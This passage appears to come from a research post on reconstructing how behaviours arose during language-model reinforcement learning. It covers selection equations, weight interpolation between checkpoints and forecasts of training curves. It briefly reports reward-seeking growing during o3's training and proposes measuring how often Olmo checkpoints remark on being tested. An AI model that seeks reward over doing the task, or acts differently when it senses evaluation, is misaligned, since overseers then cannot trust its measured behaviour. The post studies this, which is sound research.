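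The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. It recommends testing the theory on models in which researchers can set the starting rate and the advantage. Results from real models are also mixed. Reward-seeking grew during o3's reinforcement learning, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3.

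### Running the equation backwards

Even if the simple selection equation were exactly right, a final checkpoint would not reveal how a behaviour had developed. The table shows two behaviours over 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Step | Starts at 5%, g = 0.01 | Starts at 30%, g = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| 300 (final checkpoint) | 51.4% | 51.3% |
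| 400, if training continued | 74.2% | 58.7% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the first behaviour, but more than half of the second existed before reinforcement learning began. Nobody could tell these two histories apart using only the final models, because the behaviours occur at almost the same rate, 51.4% and 51.3%. Distinguishing those rates would take millions of transcripts, and a tiny change in g would make them identical.

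The problem is that the final rate gives one equation with two unknowns:

ln[p_T/(1 − p_T)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + gT

where T is the number of steps. Any rise in the starting rate can be offset by a smaller advantage. Reflection's equation has the same problem.

A checkpoint from the start of reinforcement learning would supply p₀, and the equation would then give g, but only as the average advantage over the run. Suppose g was 0.03 for the first 150 steps and −0.01 for the next 150. The average is still 0.01, so a behaviour that started at 5% would still end at 51%, but it would have reached 83% at step 150. Assuming a constant advantage would give 19% for that step. Advantages can easily change during real training. For example, Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times during the run that taught Beam its agentic skills.

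The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. For a behaviour that went from 5% to 51% in 300 steps with a constant advantage, Reflection's equation gives a rate of 11% at the halfway point, and the simpler one gives 19%. Researchers with only the two end checkpoints could not tell which figure was closer to the true rate.

An outsider who knew the reward function could instead measure g on the final model and work backwards to the starting rate. This fails if the behaviour has become nearly universal. With g = 0.02, the odds grow about 400-fold in 300 steps. If all of 1,000 final transcripts show the behaviour, its true rate is probably above 99.7%, so it could have started anywhere from 45% upwards. Every starting rate in that range leads to nearly the same result, which makes the result easy to forecast but the starting rate hard to reconstruct.

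### Could two checkpoints fill in the middle?

Another approach is to reconstruct the weights themselves. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that reinforcement learning changes weights in a surprisingly simple way. For each matrix of weights, they subtracted the values before reinforcement learning from those after it and split the difference, ΔW, into a sum of simple patterns:

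ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term consists of two lists of numbers, u and v, and a strength σ. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but one term needs only about 8,200 numbers. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest term of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance.

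The first term also changed in a nearly straight line as training continued, so the team could predict its later values from a short early period, with an average error below 5%. By jumping ahead to the predicted weights, they reduced the amount of training by a factor of up to 2.5 and kept more than 96% of the final reasoning performance.

If the path is straight, a researcher who has the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning could build the ones in between:

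W(s) = W_before + s·ΔW

with s running from 0 to 1. The model at s = 0.5 would stand in for the missing halfway checkpoint, and the researcher could test it for any behaviour. The behaviour wouldn't have to change in a straight line, so this method could in principle reveal a habit that rose and fell.

The path may not be straight enough to predict from. R², the measure of linearity, averaged 0.914, but it describes how well each matrix's main direction predicts accuracy. That direction contains thousands of numbers and was fitted to far fewer checkpoints, so a good fit is less surprising than it looks. The successful forecasts are stronger evidence that the path is straight, but some parts of the network, especially the attention layers, followed irregular paths, and the first term captured less of the improvement early in training.

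The experiments also measured reasoning rather than habits such as remarking on tests. The terms that Cai and colleagues discarded had little effect on reasoning scores, but they could still affect other behaviour. Because the constructed models lie on a smooth line, they would also lack the noise that a high learning rate adds to a real intermediate checkpoint.

The method is least suitable when the two checkpoints are a base model and a finished assistant. Cai and colleagues found neither property in SFT, which changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Suppose SFT moves a model 30 units in one direction and reinforcement learning then moves it 1 unit at right angles to that. On the straight line from the base model to the finished assistant, the point closest to the real SFT checkpoint already includes 99.9% of the change from reinforcement learning, so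 a researcher moving along the line would never find a model that had been through SFT alone.

Olmo 3 would make a good test case. Researchers could construct models between its DPO checkpoint and its final checkpoint, measure how often these models remark on being tested, and compare the results with those from the ten real RLVR checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined. A close match would justify trying the method on models whose developers publish only the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning.

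### How predictable are ordinary training runs?

Weights follow a much less regular path in pretraining. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart to test whether recent changes in the weights predicted the next 5,000 steps. Biases and other small sets of weights were fairly predictable. The large matrices that make up most of the network were mostly unpredictable. Small groups of weights within them were predictable, but not the same groups throughout training.

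In the smallest Pythia model, weights in the large matrices became more likely to reverse direction than to continue. Noise around a fixed value would produce this pattern. If a weight has independent random values at three checkpoints, it moves in the same direction twice only when the second value lies between the other two, which happens a third of the time. A line drawn through two such checkpoints would show the overall drift, but not the weight's actual value at any point between them.

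Loss and reward curves are easier to predict than individual weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings and extracts from its code. The forecasters included 11 language models and several statistical methods. On the study's skill score, 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value.

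| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

A skill of 0.66 means that the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. For reinforcement learning, the typical error was still more than half of that baseline. Forecasts were also worse for runs that people had uploaded to Hugging Face with few recorded measurements, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

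Knowing the developer's plans helped predict the results when the early training curve contained no clue. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving forecasters examples of related runs reduced their error on loss curves by 39%. Published histories like OLMo's might therefore help outsiders guess how a similar private run developed, if they know its settings. But the forecasters predicted the end of a run from its beginning, and an outsider with a final checkpoint has to do the reverse. Researchers could test this with the same training logs by hiding the first 80% of each curve instead of the last 80%.
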